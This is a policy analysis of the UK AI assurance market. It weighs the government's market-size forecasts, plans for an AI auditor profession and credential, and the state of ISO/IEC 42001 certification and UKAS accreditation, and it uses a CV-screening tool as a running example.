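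Frontier named four barriers within the assurance market. The first is information asymmetry, which here means that buyers struggle to judge quality. The second is positive externalities, or benefits to people who don't pay. For example, job applicants gain from a fair CV tool, but the employer doesn't count their gain when deciding whether to buy an audit. The third is uncertainty about the AI market, which makes both buyers and sellers hesitate. The fourth is coordination failure, which occurs, for example, when providers wait for common standards that nobody will develop until there are more providers.

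The £18.8 billion figure depends on removing a different set of barriers, those that hold back AI adoption in general. The roadmap gives no model or source for it. Since the roadmap uses the same starting value of £1.01 billion, the larger figure may be a more optimistic scenario from Frontier's work. In that case, only the ministers' choice of scenario changed between the two publications. Neither the roadmap nor the accompanying written statement explains the difference.

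The roadmap has the market reaching "over £18.8 billion", but DSIT's written statement to Parliament on the same day put the market's potential at "as much as £18.8 billion". The figure is a minimum in the first wording and a maximum in the second. Reading it as a maximum is safer because it depends on barriers disappearing.

In 2024, DSIT compared AI assurance with a "mature assurance ecosystem for cyber security" worth nearly £4 billion. The UK government's earlier assurance roadmap had used the same figure for the whole British cyber security industry in 2019, which had 43,000 workers. To meet the second forecast, AI assurance would have to become almost five times as large as that industry was. Unless each worker produced much more than now, it would also need nearly three times as many workers as the 86,139 that DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found in the entire AI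 sector. Providers already struggle to recruit, so the forecast probably requires a great deal of automation.

The AI sector has grown faster than 30.5% a year, however. Its GVA rose from £3.7 billion in 2022 to £11.8 billion in 2024, or almost 80% a year. But large, diversified companies such as Amazon accounted for most of the increase. In 2024 they generated 96% of the sector's extra revenue, while the revenue of dedicated AI companies rose by only 9%. Most assurance specialists resemble the dedicated companies more than they resemble Amazon.

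### Whether the larger forecast is circular

The government expects assurance to encourage AI adoption, and adoption to increase sales of assurance. The £18.8 billion forecast assumes that barriers to adoption will fall, so citing it as evidence that assurance will lower them would be circular.

The two effects can still both be real. Each could reinforce the other, and economists can model a feedback of this kind. Suppose that assurance sales rise in proportion to AI use, and that a 1% rise in assurance sales increases AI use by *b*%. If cheaper software then increases AI use by 1%, assurance sales also rise by 1%, which increases AI use by a further *b*%, and so on. For small changes, the total increase is

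1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *b*) per cent

provided that *b* is less than 1. If *b* is 0.1, the original 1% becomes about 1.1%. If *b* is 0.5, it becomes 2%.

The value of *b* greatly affects how much causes other than assurance must increase AI use for the forecast to hold. To reach £18.8 billion instead of £6.53 billion, the market must end up 2.9 times as large. If *b* is 0.1, those other causes would have to make AI use in 2035 about 2.6 times what it would otherwise have been. If *b* is 0.5, they would have to make it only 1.7 times as large. These values of *b* are illustrative, and the roadmap doesn't estimate the real one.

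Frontier Economics had already modelled part of this loop for the government in *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which compared hypothetical ways of regulating AI, including a central AI regulator and changes to existing sector rules. The report estimated how a change in customers' trust would affect their spending on AI, but described the finding as indicative. A model of assurance would also need an estimate of how much an audit changes trust.

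Lack of trust is also only one reason organisations hold back. In interviews for the 2023 sector study, DSIT's researchers heard about poor access to data for training new products, too little information about how well products perform in a given sector, and customers' reluctance to adopt disruptive technology. Assurance could supply the missing information about performance and might reassure some reluctant customers, but it would not improve companies' access to training data.

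DSIT also assumes that assurance will grow along with AI. It calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning that demand for it follows from the use of AI. To support its optimism, the department cited an American trade agency's prediction that the UK AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035. That is around thirty times the £23.9 billion that AI companies in the UK earned in 2024.

Some growth in assurance seems likely if many more organisations use AI, but it need not be proportional. If 500 employers buy the same CV-screening tool, one audit of the tool could serve them all, though each might still need advice on how to use it. Companies can also adopt AI without buying any assurance. The AI sector's GVA tripled between 2022 and 2024, which is far faster than Frontier's trend of about 18.5% a year for the assurance market. GVA is an imperfect measure of how widely people use AI, but the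 comparison suggests that growth in AI use and growth in assurance are only weakly related.

### The $276 billion world market

A much larger forecast also appears in British policy debates. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a paper for the Social Market Foundation think tank, cites a forecast by the venture capital firm Juniper Ventures that the global market for AI assurance technology will reach $276 billion by 2030. Juniper put the market at $1.6 billion in 2023, so it would have to more than double every year for seven years.

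Juniper's forecast covers five areas:

- techniques to align AI with its developers' goals
- security for AI systems and the hardware they run on
- tools for auditing AI
- tools for managing its risks
- ways to identify AI-generated content and AI agents

Only part of this resembles the services in DSIT's roadmap. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways list watermarks, content moderation and tamper-proof enclosures for computer chips among their examples. They note that the definition includes technologies that don't exist yet, whereas DSIT's own portfolio covers techniques already in use.

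The British and global estimates are hard to reconcile. The British estimate of £1.01 billion is about $1.3 billion, or four-fifths of what Juniper thought the whole world spent a year earlier on a broader range of products. Even if the global market doubled in 2024, Britain would have had around 40% of it. One of the estimates must be badly wrong, or they measure different things.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculate that British companies could earn almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year by 2030 if they won the same share of this market as they had of global cyber security in 2022, about 8.5%. This is close to the roadmap's £18.8 billion, but it is revenue rather than GVA and is for a date five years earlier. No document connects the two figures. The 2023 sector study also gives £18.8 billion as the private investment in British AI companies since 2016, which appears to be another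 coincidence.

A more recent forecast suggests that $276 billion is far too high. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, expects the world market for securing AI to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. That is growth of about 60% in a year, and at the same pace the market would be worth about $20 billion in 2030. Security is one of Juniper's five areas, so the other four would have to supply more than $250 billion. Gartner may define security more narrowly than Juniper, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

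### Newer estimates

Frontier's estimate of the British market still seems to be the latest official one. In June 2026, techUK was still saying that the market was worth over £1 billion in 2024 and could reach nearly £19 billion by 2035.

A new count using Frontier's definitions could help show which forecast is closer, though perhaps not yet. In 2026 the market would be worth about £1.4 billion on the slower path and £1.7 billion on the faster one, and the uncertainty in the original £1.01 billion estimate could easily be larger than that difference. By 2030 the forecasts would be £2.8 billion and £5 billion, which should be far enough apart to distinguish. If the new count also separated firms that check other companies' systems from those that check their own, it would give the first official figure for the third-party market that the roadmap is meant to build.

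## Turning AI assurance into a profession

The UK government plans to improve the quality of AI assurance mainly by turning it into a profession, with agreed skills, a code of conduct and eventually a formal credential. An employer that can't judge a bias audit of its CV-screening tool might still be able to check whether the auditor is qualified.

In December 2026 that credential was still some way off. The consortium meant to prepare for it had been working for six months and had apparently published neither the code nor the list of skills. The evidence on whether a profession would help therefore comes from interviews with people who already do the work, and from cyber security, where the UK has been trying something very similar since 2021.

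### Certificates, registers and protected titles

In the roadmap, the UK government distinguishes professional certification from registration. A certificate shows that a person has completed training or passed an assessment in a subject. For registration, an authority judges people's existing skills and experience against a professional standard and adds those who meet it to a register.

A protected title is a stronger measure, because the law or a royal charter reserves it for people who qualify. Groves and colleagues give chartered surveyors and accountants as examples. In some professions, such as dentistry, the law reserves the work as well as the title.

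| Credential | What the holder has shown | Could someone without it sell an AI audit? | What can happen after bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Completed training or passed an assessment | Yes | Often nothing, unless the certifier also enforces a code of conduct |
| Registration | Met a standard for skills and conduct | Yes, if the register is voluntary | The authority can remove the person from the register |
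| Protected title | Met the conditions attached to the title | Yes, but not under that title | The person can lose the title |

The difference matters most when an auditor does bad work. Suppose she skips half the tests on a CV tool and reports that it is unbiased. If she holds only a certificate, it still shows that she passed the exam. If she is on a register, its keeper could remove her, but if the register is voluntary, she can still sell audits to anyone who doesn't check it. Groves and colleagues conclude that any scheme will need a way to punish malpractice, and two of their interviewees thought regulators could provide it. So far, the UK plan doesn't give regulators this role.

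### Why the profession came first

The idea of an AI assurance profession predates the roadmap. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit looked for lessons in other industries' certification schemes. Its predecessor, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, thought in 2021 that it was too early to choose a model.

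In 2025 DSIT chose to prioritise credentials for people over certifying methods or accrediting firms. It expected credentials to help firms show that their staff were competent, which would reassure customers and bring in business. Government backing would also make people who wanted to enter the field more confident that a qualification was worth the money and would lead to a job.

DSIT also said that demand for a profession was growing. It cited a call by BCS for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and certificates that the Alliance for Data Science Professionals had developed for data scientists. Both examples come from organisations that would supply credentials. DSIT gave no evidence that buyers of assurance were asking for credentials, though buyers who can't judge quality would have good reason to.

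DSIT held back from certifying AI assurance methods partly because experts haven't yet agreed on the best ones, and a quality mark could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. The same concern applies to certifying people, because experts haven't agreed on what an assurer should be able to do either. A better argument for certifying people rather than methods is that some of the knowledge they need, such as statistics and equality law, is well established and will stay useful whichever testing methods become standard.

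The government warned that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". The field is young and overlaps with data science, cyber security and data privacy, and most of the training courses a profession depends on don't exist yet. The government therefore wants the code of ethics and the skills framework first, and a certification or registration scheme later.

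That scheme would probably begin with AI auditing, which the government considers relatively mature and especially important for independent checks. People who do red teaming or impact assessments would have to wait. Auditing is a sensible place to start, but practitioners disagree about how the word should be used. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed, particularly those with a background in finance, said that "audit" has a precise regulatory meaning and that nobody should use it loosely. Others found it useful for explaining their services to clients. Anyone who designs a certificate for AI auditors will have to decide which of these groups it is for.

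### The consortium

The technologist Emma McGuigan chairs the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, is vice-chair. BCS lists these other core members:

- UKAS, the national accreditation body
- BSI, the national standards body
- the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute
- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the Chartered Quality Institute, a professional body for quality managers
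- two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall

There are also observers and an industry advisory group under techUK. None of the core members is a specialist AI assurance company, so the firms whose staff would join the new profession take part mainly through the advisory group. techUK intends the group to include companies that build assurance tools and companies that buy and use AI.

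The consortium has five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Workstream | Main task | First-year output |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | Define what assurers need to know, taking account of existing frameworks in fields such as cyber security and internal audit | A skills and competencies framework |
| Code of ethics and registration | Set expectations for behaviour, independence and accountability | A voluntary code and a process for registration |
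| Information access | Map what assurers need from the companies they examine | Requirements on information access |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Compare the UK's approach with those of the EU, the US and others | Recommendations on standards and on making UK credentials usable abroad |
| Building the profession | Consider how the profession could grow and gain formal recognition | A vision paper and recommendations |

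Before the launch, BCS described a smaller programme. In March 2026, its *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* listed the consortium's three core outputs as the code, the skills framework and guidance on access. At that stage, international standards and the future of the profession were subjects for the consortium to examine.

Registration has also moved ahead of the government's plan, which was to finish the code and the framework before considering a scheme. BCS now calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code, and expects a registration process within the year. Meanwhile, the fifth workstream is supposed to explore whether certification or registration would be better. If the second workstream has designed a register by the time the fifth reports, that choice will already be partly made.

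techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for an event on 28 September, described the consortium's code, skills framework and access map as "underway", but none of them appears to have come out by early December. The notice also said that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

The consortium took nine months to set up but isn't late by its own timetable. Its outputs are due about 21 months after the roadmap, and the certification or registration scheme would come after that. BCS announced only an "initial period of one year" for the consortium, and DSIT, which convened it, no longer exists.

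### What an AI auditor needs to know

The skills framework may be the hardest output to write. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute studied what AI auditors need to know, as an example of the wider assurance field. According to the roadmap's summary, every audit role requires knowledge of AI risks and how to reduce them, of legal and ethical compliance, and of the client's sector. Auditors must also be able to judge a system's effects on society.

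According to the research, beyond this common core, people who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skills, and people who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. For the CV tool, a governance auditor might check whether the employer really sends disabled applicants to a human reviewer, while a technical auditor would test how the software scores them.

The research also found no clear way into the work. Assurance firms train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. Official descriptions of related occupations include the relevant skills, but not AI audit itself or the combination of skills it needs. Cari Miller, who heads research at an American AI governance organisation, told a panel at a conference of the accountancy body ICAEW, "There's no university course for this" (ICAEW, *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, 2025).

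For *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, model evaluation, technical standards or training. They agreed on three areas of expertise:

- **Technical knowledge**, especially data science and statistics, to test systems and interpret the results.
- **Legal and policy knowledge**, including the ability to turn a legal requirement into a technical specification.
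- **Risk management**, which includes knowing the difference between helping a client prepare for an audit and carrying out the audit.

They disagreed about how to apply this expertise and how much of each kind a job requires. When Groves and colleagues asked about core practices, the answers covered too many methods and disciplines to form a coherent set of activities. The agreement on three broad areas therefore gives the consortium an outline for its framework but little of the detail.

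The study is small, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that the interviewees' interests may conflict. The Turing research is also hard to weigh, because the government's summary omits the number of auditors who took part. But the two broadly agree, which is somewhat reassuring. The main difference is that the Turing research treats sector knowledge as essential for everyone and deep technical skill as a specialism, while the interviewees put technical knowledge among the three essentials.

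Most interviewees doubted that any one person would have deep expertise in all three areas, and preferred a team of specialists. Miller likewise called AI assurance a "team sport". But the specialists have to understand each other. For example, a lawyer who knows when a hiring practice is indirectly discriminatory must explain this well enough for a statistician to design the right test, and the statistician must explain what the result does and doesn't prove.

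An individual's credential doesn't show whether a whole team has the skills an audit needs. A firm could employ one certified lawyer, advertise "certified AI auditors" and have nobody who can test a model. Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, with separate tracks for skills such as technical testing, risk management and law. A buyer could then check that the team was certified in all the necessary tracks, provided the buyer knew which ones the job needed.

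The IAPP, a US-based association of privacy professionals, published a skills framework of its own on 30 September 2026. According to Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, the IAPP collected between January and July 2026 public job descriptions that called for AI governance work. It combined them with its surveys since 2023 and with British and American research, including the roadmap and *Going pro?*. It sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. The framework has two parts, one on executives' responsibilities and one on professional roles.

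The IAPP's framework is much broader than the consortium's will be, because assurance is only one of its eight types. It describes the work that employers assign, whereas the consortium's has to say what a competent assurer can do. Job descriptions are good evidence of what employers want, but employers who can't recognise a good AI audit may not know what to ask for in an auditor.

The IAPP's surveys also lean towards privacy professionals. According to the surveys, the privacy team has the main responsibility for AI governance in 67% of companies. But Casovan told the advertising trade publication AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias" (*Who Actually Owns AI Governance*).

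BCS wants the consortium to draw on the Skills Framework for the Information Age, an international catalogue of digital skills. SFIA, the organisation behind the catalogue, also regards AI assurance as a set of responsibilities spread across several roles.

Anything the consortium writes could soon be out of date. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Toxicologists on the UK register recertify every five years, and AI auditors would probably have to do so more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* reports that ISACA, an international body that trains and certifies IT auditors, expects AI to take over most technical tasks and leave people with those that depend on context, communication and final decisions.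 If ISACA is right, a framework that concentrates on running tests would become outdated soonest.

### The example of cyber security

The roadmap's model for professionalisation is the UK Cyber Security Council. It became an independent body in March 2021 and received a royal charter the following year, which made it the only organisation that can award chartered status to cyber security professionals. It wrote a standard for competence and ethics and piloted it in two specialisms, risk management and secure system design. Two membership bodies, (ISC)² and the Chartered Institute of Information Security, assessed applicants from their own members, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Security Council Creates Chartered Qualification for Industry Pros*.

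Just over 100 people joined the Cyber Security Council's register after the pilots, according to National Technology News' *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*. The Council now awards four titles, from Associate to Chartered. In Government Technology's *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap*, it describes its list as the first live national register of the profession. In April 2026 it opened the Associate title to people looking for their first job in the field, who must show competence in five areas and commit to 75 hours of further training over three years.

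The register had passed 1,000 people, roughly ten times the first cohort, by the time of teiss' *The Associate Cyber Security Professional registration*. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* puts the industry's workforce at 69,600, so the register is equivalent to about 1.4% of it. The comparison is rough because that workforce includes people in sales and administration, while many security specialists work outside the industry, for banks, hospitals and other organisations. If AI assurance registered the same proportion of its estimated 12,572 workers, it would have about 180 people on its register.

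The Council wants everyone in the profession to register. In its 2024–25 accounts, the UK Cyber Security Council (2025) said it would keep working with the government to find an opportunity for legislation supporting registration. Perhaps it doubts that a voluntary register will ever reach most of the profession.

There is little evidence on whether the quality of the work has improved. In the foreword to the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025), a minister wrote that the Council's standards had been "well-received", but this is evidence of popularity rather than quality. Skills shortages persist. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Security Council Launches Associate Cyber Security Profession* cites government estimates that half of British businesses lack basic cyber skills and that 49% of cyber security firms had trouble filling technical jobs in the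 previous year. These shortages don't show that the Council has failed, because its register identifies skilled people rather than training them, and has too few people on it to have noticeably changed national figures.

Researchers could test the Council's register directly by planting a known number of flaws in a computer system and comparing how many registered and unregistered people find. No such study seems to exist. The consortium could test its own assessment of AI auditors the same way, by giving them a CV tool deliberately biased against, say, applicants with gaps in their employment. If the people who pass the assessment find the bias no more often than those who fail, the assessment needs changing.

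The UK Cyber Security Council registered its first professionals about two years after becoming independent, which shows that the UK can build a professional register fairly quickly. But the Council could rely on established membership bodies to assess applicants, and people had been working in cyber security for decades. AI assurance is newer, and its practitioners are spread across several professions.

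### Whether credentials would improve the audits

Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought some form of certification or accreditation would be useful, but several doubted that it would prove much. One, who had a stake in certification, said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to know which are which. A client who can't tell a good auditor from a bad one may have the same difficulty with certificates. techUK's *Workshop Round up* (2025), which summarises a discussion among more than 50 people in the field, also warns that credentials are "not a silver bullet".

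Experienced auditors may not bother to apply, and Groves and colleagues point out that a certificate could then become a sign of inexperience. Suppose 100 people sell AI audits and 60 of them are competent. Nine in ten of the competent auditors would pass an exam, as would four in ten of the others. All 40 of the others take it because they need something to show clients, but some of the competent ones skip it because they already have enough work.

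| Competent auditors who take the exam | Competent share of people with the certificate | Competent share of people without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 77% | 20% |
| 30 | 63% | 58% |
| 20 | 53% | 64% |

The exam is the same in every row. The certificate is a very good guide for the buyer when everyone takes the exam, but when only 20 of the competent auditors take it, the buyer is better off choosing an auditor without a certificate.

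Registration could reduce this problem by recognising past work, so veterans don't have to take a beginner's course. Large customers could help by hiring only registered auditors, which would give veterans a reason to apply. A harder exam would also improve the figures, but it would fail more people who are competent.

Someone with a general certificate in AI assurance may also feel qualified to approve a system in finance or healthcare without knowing that sector's rules. Groves and colleagues worry that auditors could then wrongly clear systems that pose serious risks. The modular tracks are meant to prevent this, but they make the credential more complicated for buyers.

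Even a well-designed exam tests only ability, and the auditors who misreported in Gujarat were already qualified. A code of ethics addresses conduct directly, and registration helps enforce it if auditors who are removed from the register also lose clients. But client complaints won't be enough to catch careless auditors, because an employer who buys a careless audit of a CV tool may never discover the problem. Whoever keeps the register would need to recheck a sample of audits, which the consortium's published tasks don't mention.

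### Small firms and unusual backgrounds

A credential can also keep good people out. Training is already expensive, according to the Turing research, and the costs of an exam, an annual fee and time away from work are harder for a three-person firm to absorb than for a large consultancy. If a scheme requires certified specialists in law, statistics and risk management, a small firm may not be able to hire enough of them.

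The loss would affect audit quality as well as the careers of those excluded. The roadmap says assurers need varied backgrounds to challenge the assumptions built into AI systems. A sociologist who has studied hiring might see that a CV tool penalises career breaks before a data scientist thinks to test for it. At the techUK workshop, participants wanted professional bodies to recognise experience as well as formal study, especially in ethics and social impact.

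But a credential can also help outsiders. A new firm lacks the reputation that helps a well-known consultancy sell audits, so a place on a respected register would give clients useful evidence of its competence. The Cyber Security Council designed its Associate title partly for people who have the skills but can't prove them to employers. Holders may have learned through apprenticeships, bootcamps or private study.

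Whether small firms gain or lose will therefore depend on the entry requirements. If the consortium asks for a portfolio of past audits, newcomers will need the credential to get the work that would qualify them for it. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners, which would avoid this problem. But Groves and colleagues also note that a certificate with broad and simple requirements is weaker evidence of competence.

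### Bodies that sell what they design

Several of the organisations shaping the profession would benefit from it financially. BCS called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and the government cited this as evidence of demand. After the roadmap came out, BCS said its own recommendations featured throughout. It now leads the consortium designing the registration process, and it sells memberships and qualifications, including a certificate in the ethical building of AI. In September 2026 its deputy president, Emma Logan, argued that the whole AI industry needs to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*).

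Other organisations are in a similar position to BCS. BSI is helping to build the skills framework and sells an algorithm auditing service. The IAPP sells an AI governance certificate. ISACA offers credentials in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk, and plans to add one in AI governance in early 2027. Its chief global strategy officer, Chris Dimitriadis, told journalists in October that "we need more AI training".

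None of this shows that these bodies are wrong, or that BCS has steered the consortium for its own benefit. Organisations that have run exams and disciplinary procedures for years would probably do it better than a government department starting from nothing. The consortium also includes members with less to gain from selling credentials, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. But the financial interest could affect the details, for instance by favouring paid courses over proof of experience, or frequent renewals over occasional ones.

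Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought their own organisation was best placed to certify assurers, but interviewees generally agreed that the government or a national accreditation scheme should back whichever body does so. Groves and colleagues warn that without such a body, the industry could fall under the control of organisations that put other interests first.

One way to limit the conflict is to separate the body that writes the standard from those that sell courses and assessments. In its pilots, the Cyber Security Council owned the standard and left the assessments to others, but the separation was incomplete because the assessors were judging their own members. The government could also require that only accredited trainers deliver AI assurance certificates, an option it mentioned in the roadmap but has not adopted. BCS has not yet said who would run a register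 of AI assurers or what registration would cost.

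## Certifying methods and accrediting firms

In the roadmap, the UK government judged the market too young for certifying the methods that assurance providers use or accrediting the providers themselves. UKAS nevertheless now accredits firms that certify how companies manage their AI, and BSI has begun selling new assessments of AI products. But an employer still has no officially recognised way to tell a good bias audit of a CV-screening tool from a bad one.

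### From a standard to a certificate

Certification involves a standards body, a certifier and an accreditor. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that came out in 2023, shows how they fit together:

1. A standards body sets requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 sets them for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses.
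2. A certification body, or certifier, audits an organisation against the standard. If the supplier of the CV tool meets the requirements, the certifier gives it a certificate.
3. UKAS checks the certifier, and accredits it for that standard if it is competent and impartial.

UKAS also judges the certifiers against two standards, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any kind of management system and requires competence, impartiality and consistency. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those who certify AI management systems, especially on technical competence. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) dates the publication of ISO/IEC 42006 to July 2025. Before then, certifiers could sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates even though no international standard covered what they should know about AI.

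UKAS also watches certifiers at work. In September 2025 it reported that it was carrying out "witnessed assessments" in the UK, the United States, China and India. This oversight lets an employer rely on a certificate from an unfamiliar firm, provided that the firm is accredited. Buyers can use UKAS's CertCheck service to check whether a firm is accredited.

The supplier still chooses and pays the certifier, as the plants did in Gujarat. Accreditation partly remedies this, because a lax certifier could lose it. But certifiers presumably behave well while UKAS is watching, so surprise back-checks like those in Gujarat would be a harder test.

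### Methods, management systems, products and firms

People use "certified" loosely in AI assurance. The table separates three kinds of certification from accreditation.

| Check | What someone examines | A question about the CV tool | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process certification | A method that an assurance provider uses | Does the auditor's bias test follow a published method? | The government has postponed it |
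| Management-system certification | How an organisation runs its AI work | Does the supplier look for bias and act on what it finds? | UKAS-accredited certifiers offer it |
| Product certification | A particular AI system | Does the tool stay within set limits for errors and bias? | Outside the scope of the roadmap |
| Accreditation | The competence and impartiality of a certifier, laboratory or inspector | Can the employer rely on the firm that certified the supplier? | UKAS offers it to ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers; the government has postponed wider use |

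Process certification is the least familiar. The UK government gives the example of a firm that tests AI models' performance and gets its testing method certified. It also describes a BSI auditing service that uses ISO/IEC 24027 to standardise how it measures bias, and suggests that someone could develop a certificate against that standard. Such a certificate would show that an auditor measures bias consistently, but someone else would still have to decide how much bias is too much.

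The government's discussion of accreditation covers two different ideas. The government suggests that the most feasible way to improve assurance firms soon may be "accredited management system certification", in which a certifier confirms that a firm is run well enough to deliver a consistent service. It then cites UKAS's work on ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of progress, but that standard is about how organisations govern AI. A bias-auditing firm's certificate would tell clients how the firm manages its own AI, which is of little help in judging its audits.

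A bias auditor could in principle seek accreditation directly, as a testing laboratory or an inspection body. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, from iTeh Standards, summarises a European document that refers to existing standards for testing, inspection, and product certification as well as for management systems. But an accreditor can normally judge a laboratory's competence only by how it applies an agreed test method, and AI assurance has few such methods.

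### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate says about the CV tool

If the supplier shows the employer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, the employer learns that a competent outsider has examined the supplier's leadership, risk management, operational controls and performance monitoring, and how it improves them. In practice, the supplier should have someone responsible for the tool, a procedure for assessing the risk of bias and a way to respond when something goes wrong. This is useful to know because a supplier without these things might not notice if a software update made the tool less fair.

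The certificate gives no error rates and no comparison between groups. The tool might pass 300 of every 1,000 men who apply and 210 of every 1,000 equally qualified women, and its supplier might have measured and recorded this gap and assigned a team to reduce it. A rival's tool might pass 300 men and 290 women. Both suppliers could hold the certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI but no maximum gap between men and women. The duty to keep improving should push the first supplier to fix its tool, but the employer can't tell from the certificate how much progress it has made.

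The certificate might also cover only part of the supplier's business, so the employer should check that it includes the team that builds the CV tool. The employer could then ask for the supplier's latest bias results. A supplier with a working management system should have these available, so a refusal may be a sign that the system isn't working.

The employer could also seek certification for its own use of AI. This could help show whether it sends disabled applicants to a human reviewer in practice, which a certificate held by the supplier cannot establish.

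### Why the government postponed both

The government saw benefits in certifying methods. If every provider of bias audits followed the same method, clients would know what they were buying and could compare results. Since the standards are international, British firms might also find it easier to sell abroad. Accrediting firms offers similar advantages and would also make good ones easier to find.

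The government's reasons for waiting were mostly practical. Standards for performance testing, bias audits, risk assessment and AI cyber security exist, but many are new and few firms have adopted them. Certification can be slow and expensive, which is hardest on small firms. Providers also tailor their services to each client, so it is difficult to write one set of requirements that fits every service.

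The objection about tailored services is weaker for individual parts of an audit. An audit of the CV tool might combine a comparison of pass rates, a review of the training data and interviews with recruiters. The interviews will differ with every client, but the comparison of pass rates can stay the same, so a certifier could check that part alone. The auditor would then have to make clear which part the certificate covers, because clients could easily assume it covers the whole audit.

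The government also worried that certification is static. Suppose a certifier approves a bias test that uses CVs written by people, and applicants then start writing theirs with AI. The test CVs would no longer resemble the ones the tool screens. An auditor would have to choose between the certified method and a better one, and many clients would prefer the certified one.

Standards specific to AI are lacking, but auditors can still apply ISAE 3000, an existing international standard for assurance work. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) quotes Esther Mallowah, the accountancy body's head of tech policy, who pointed this out but added that it is debatable whether ISAE 3000 would be sufficient. A general standard can govern how an auditor plans the work and reports on it, but someone must still choose the test for bias.

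### The Common Criteria survey

The government's evidence that certification is slow and costly comes from cyber security. It cites a "2021 Qualtrics survey" about the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A manufacturer describes its product's security features, and a laboratory checks that they exist and work.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) used Qualtrics to collect the answers for *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* They came from Australian universities, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and a security company. They report 258 participants in the abstract but 285 in the main text, of whom 177 answered every question. The larger number is probably right, because it fits their calculation that 175 organisations, or 61%, operated in Australia.

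Only manufacturers of IT products saw the questions about barriers to certification, so far fewer people answered them, about 60 per question. The researchers found many of their participants through a Common Criteria conference, a users' forum and a list of certified products. These people know the process well, but companies that never considered certification are probably underrepresented.

Among those who answered, 61% agreed that evaluation takes too long compared with a product's life cycle, and 54% that it costs too much for the benefits it brings. Nobody strongly disagreed about the cost. This broadly supports the government, but two of its more specific claims go further than the survey:

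- The government says that certification took an average of six months to a year. Sun and colleagues took that figure from an earlier paper and did not measure it.
- It also says that many firms opted out because of the cost. The survey asked for opinions about cost and did not count how many firms had given up. Some small companies did say they couldn't afford certification, including a database start-up that had heard it might cost over $100,000.

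The government also left out a more favourable result, which is that 61% rejected the statement that certification adds no benefit to their products.

The larger problem is that the Common Criteria scheme certifies products, whereas the government was arguing about methods of assurance. A manufacturer may need a new evaluation for each software version, and one participant complained that the approved version is years old by the time the certificate arrives. An auditor, however, could certify a bias test once and use it on many products.

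Any fixed cost of certifying a method favours large firms, because they can spread it over more audits. Sun and colleagues cite an estimate of $250,000 for an average Common Criteria certification. If certifying a bias test cost that much, a firm that used the test in 500 audits would pay $500 per audit, while a firm that used it in 20 would pay $12,500. The cost for AI is unknown and could be far lower.

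Other answers in the survey support the government's point about missing standards. Certification under the Common Criteria is easier when experts have written a template of security requirements for the type of product being certified. About 46% of respondents agreed that the lack of an approved template for their products made certification difficult. One pointed out that there was no method for products that deliver some of their security from the cloud. AI auditors would face the same difficulty when there is no agreed way to test a new kind of system.

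### Accreditation since the roadmap

UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 when the roadmap came out. That month, UKAS said seven certifiers were close to finishing and another 12 were working on their applications. BSI became the first to gain accreditation, on 17 November 2025, according to BSI (2025). UKAS said it had assessed BSI's technical ability and management during and after the pilot.

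ISOQAR had also gained accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has announced that it has too. UKAS has ended the pilot, and its operations team now handles applications as ordinary business. PECB, which certifies individuals as implementers and auditors of AI management systems, reports that UKAS accredited it in August 2026 (PECB, 2026). The government's complaint in the roadmap that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates in AI assurance is therefore out of date.

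Certifiers have also begun to use AI in their own work, which could eventually raise questions about who is doing the audit. UKAS published two bulletins on the subject in March 2026. According to UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), the bulletins add no new requirements and are meant to help certifiers apply the existing ones.

This is quick progress, and it shows the market was mature enough for at least one kind of accreditation. But this accreditation covers bodies that certify companies that build and use AI, and firms that test AI systems for bias still have no scheme of their own.

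### BSI's three new schemes

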